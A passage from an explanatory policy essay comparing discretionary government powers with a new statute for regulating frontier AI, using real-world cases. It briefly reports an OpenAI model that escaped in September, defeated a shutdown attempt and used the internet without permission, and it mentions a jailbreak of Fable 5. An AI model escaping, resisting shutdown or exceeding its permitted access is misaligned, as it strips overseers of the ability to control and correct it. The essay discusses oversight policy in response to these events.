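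Discretionary powers have worked quickly at least once. Commerce restricted Fable 5 within days, Anthropic trained a new safeguard, and the model was available again in less than three weeks. A formal licensing process would probably have taken longer both to restrict the model and to restore it. Broad powers also let officials leave harmless models alone, whereas a fixed computing threshold can burden a safe model and miss a dangerous one that needed less compute. Someone who accepts this argument would want officials to publish their criteria and hire more experts, but would see little need for a new licensing law.

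The argument is strongest for products people already use, where officials can observe the problem and the company has something to lose, and weaker for secret research. Flexibility can also mean nobody outside the government knows the rules. Just Security warned in June that without broader safety regulation, Commerce might have no option except one-off private directives.

### The case for a statute

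Shavell's comparison favours regulation when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to the worst AI risks. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and investigators might never trace an attack to one of thousands of copies of an open model.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gave three further reasons to act early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and abilities spread quickly to other people. Fable 5's jailbreak is an example of the second problem, and the official in the open-weights case has until Friday because of the third.

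The September escape was a near miss. The model did no known damage, so prosecutors and plaintiffs had little basis for a case, but the failed shutdown was a fault that should be repaired before it recurs with a more capable model. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so that such faults can be fixed before they cause harm. Enforcement after harm gives companies a reason to fix these faults, but it does not entitle outsiders to know about them.

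A statute could impose duties on the developer itself, regardless of what it sells or where its users live. It could require the developer to report a model's escape within hours, give inspectors access to training systems, and let an official order a short stop that a judge would then review. OpenAI came close to describing part of this during its own pause, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further, complaining that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

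Voluntary restraint is also harder to sustain when rivals keep going. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other developers, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement could be difficult. A legal duty would apply to all developers at once and avoid the antitrust problem.

The best objection to this case is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier training run is safe. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge as models improve. An official who had to approve every run might reject nearly all of them, or approve them on weak evidence. Fast incident reports and a power to order short stops depend much less on solving that problem. For example, OpenAI's staff saw on 20 September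 that a model was using the internet without permission, and seeing this did not require a complete theory of AI safety.
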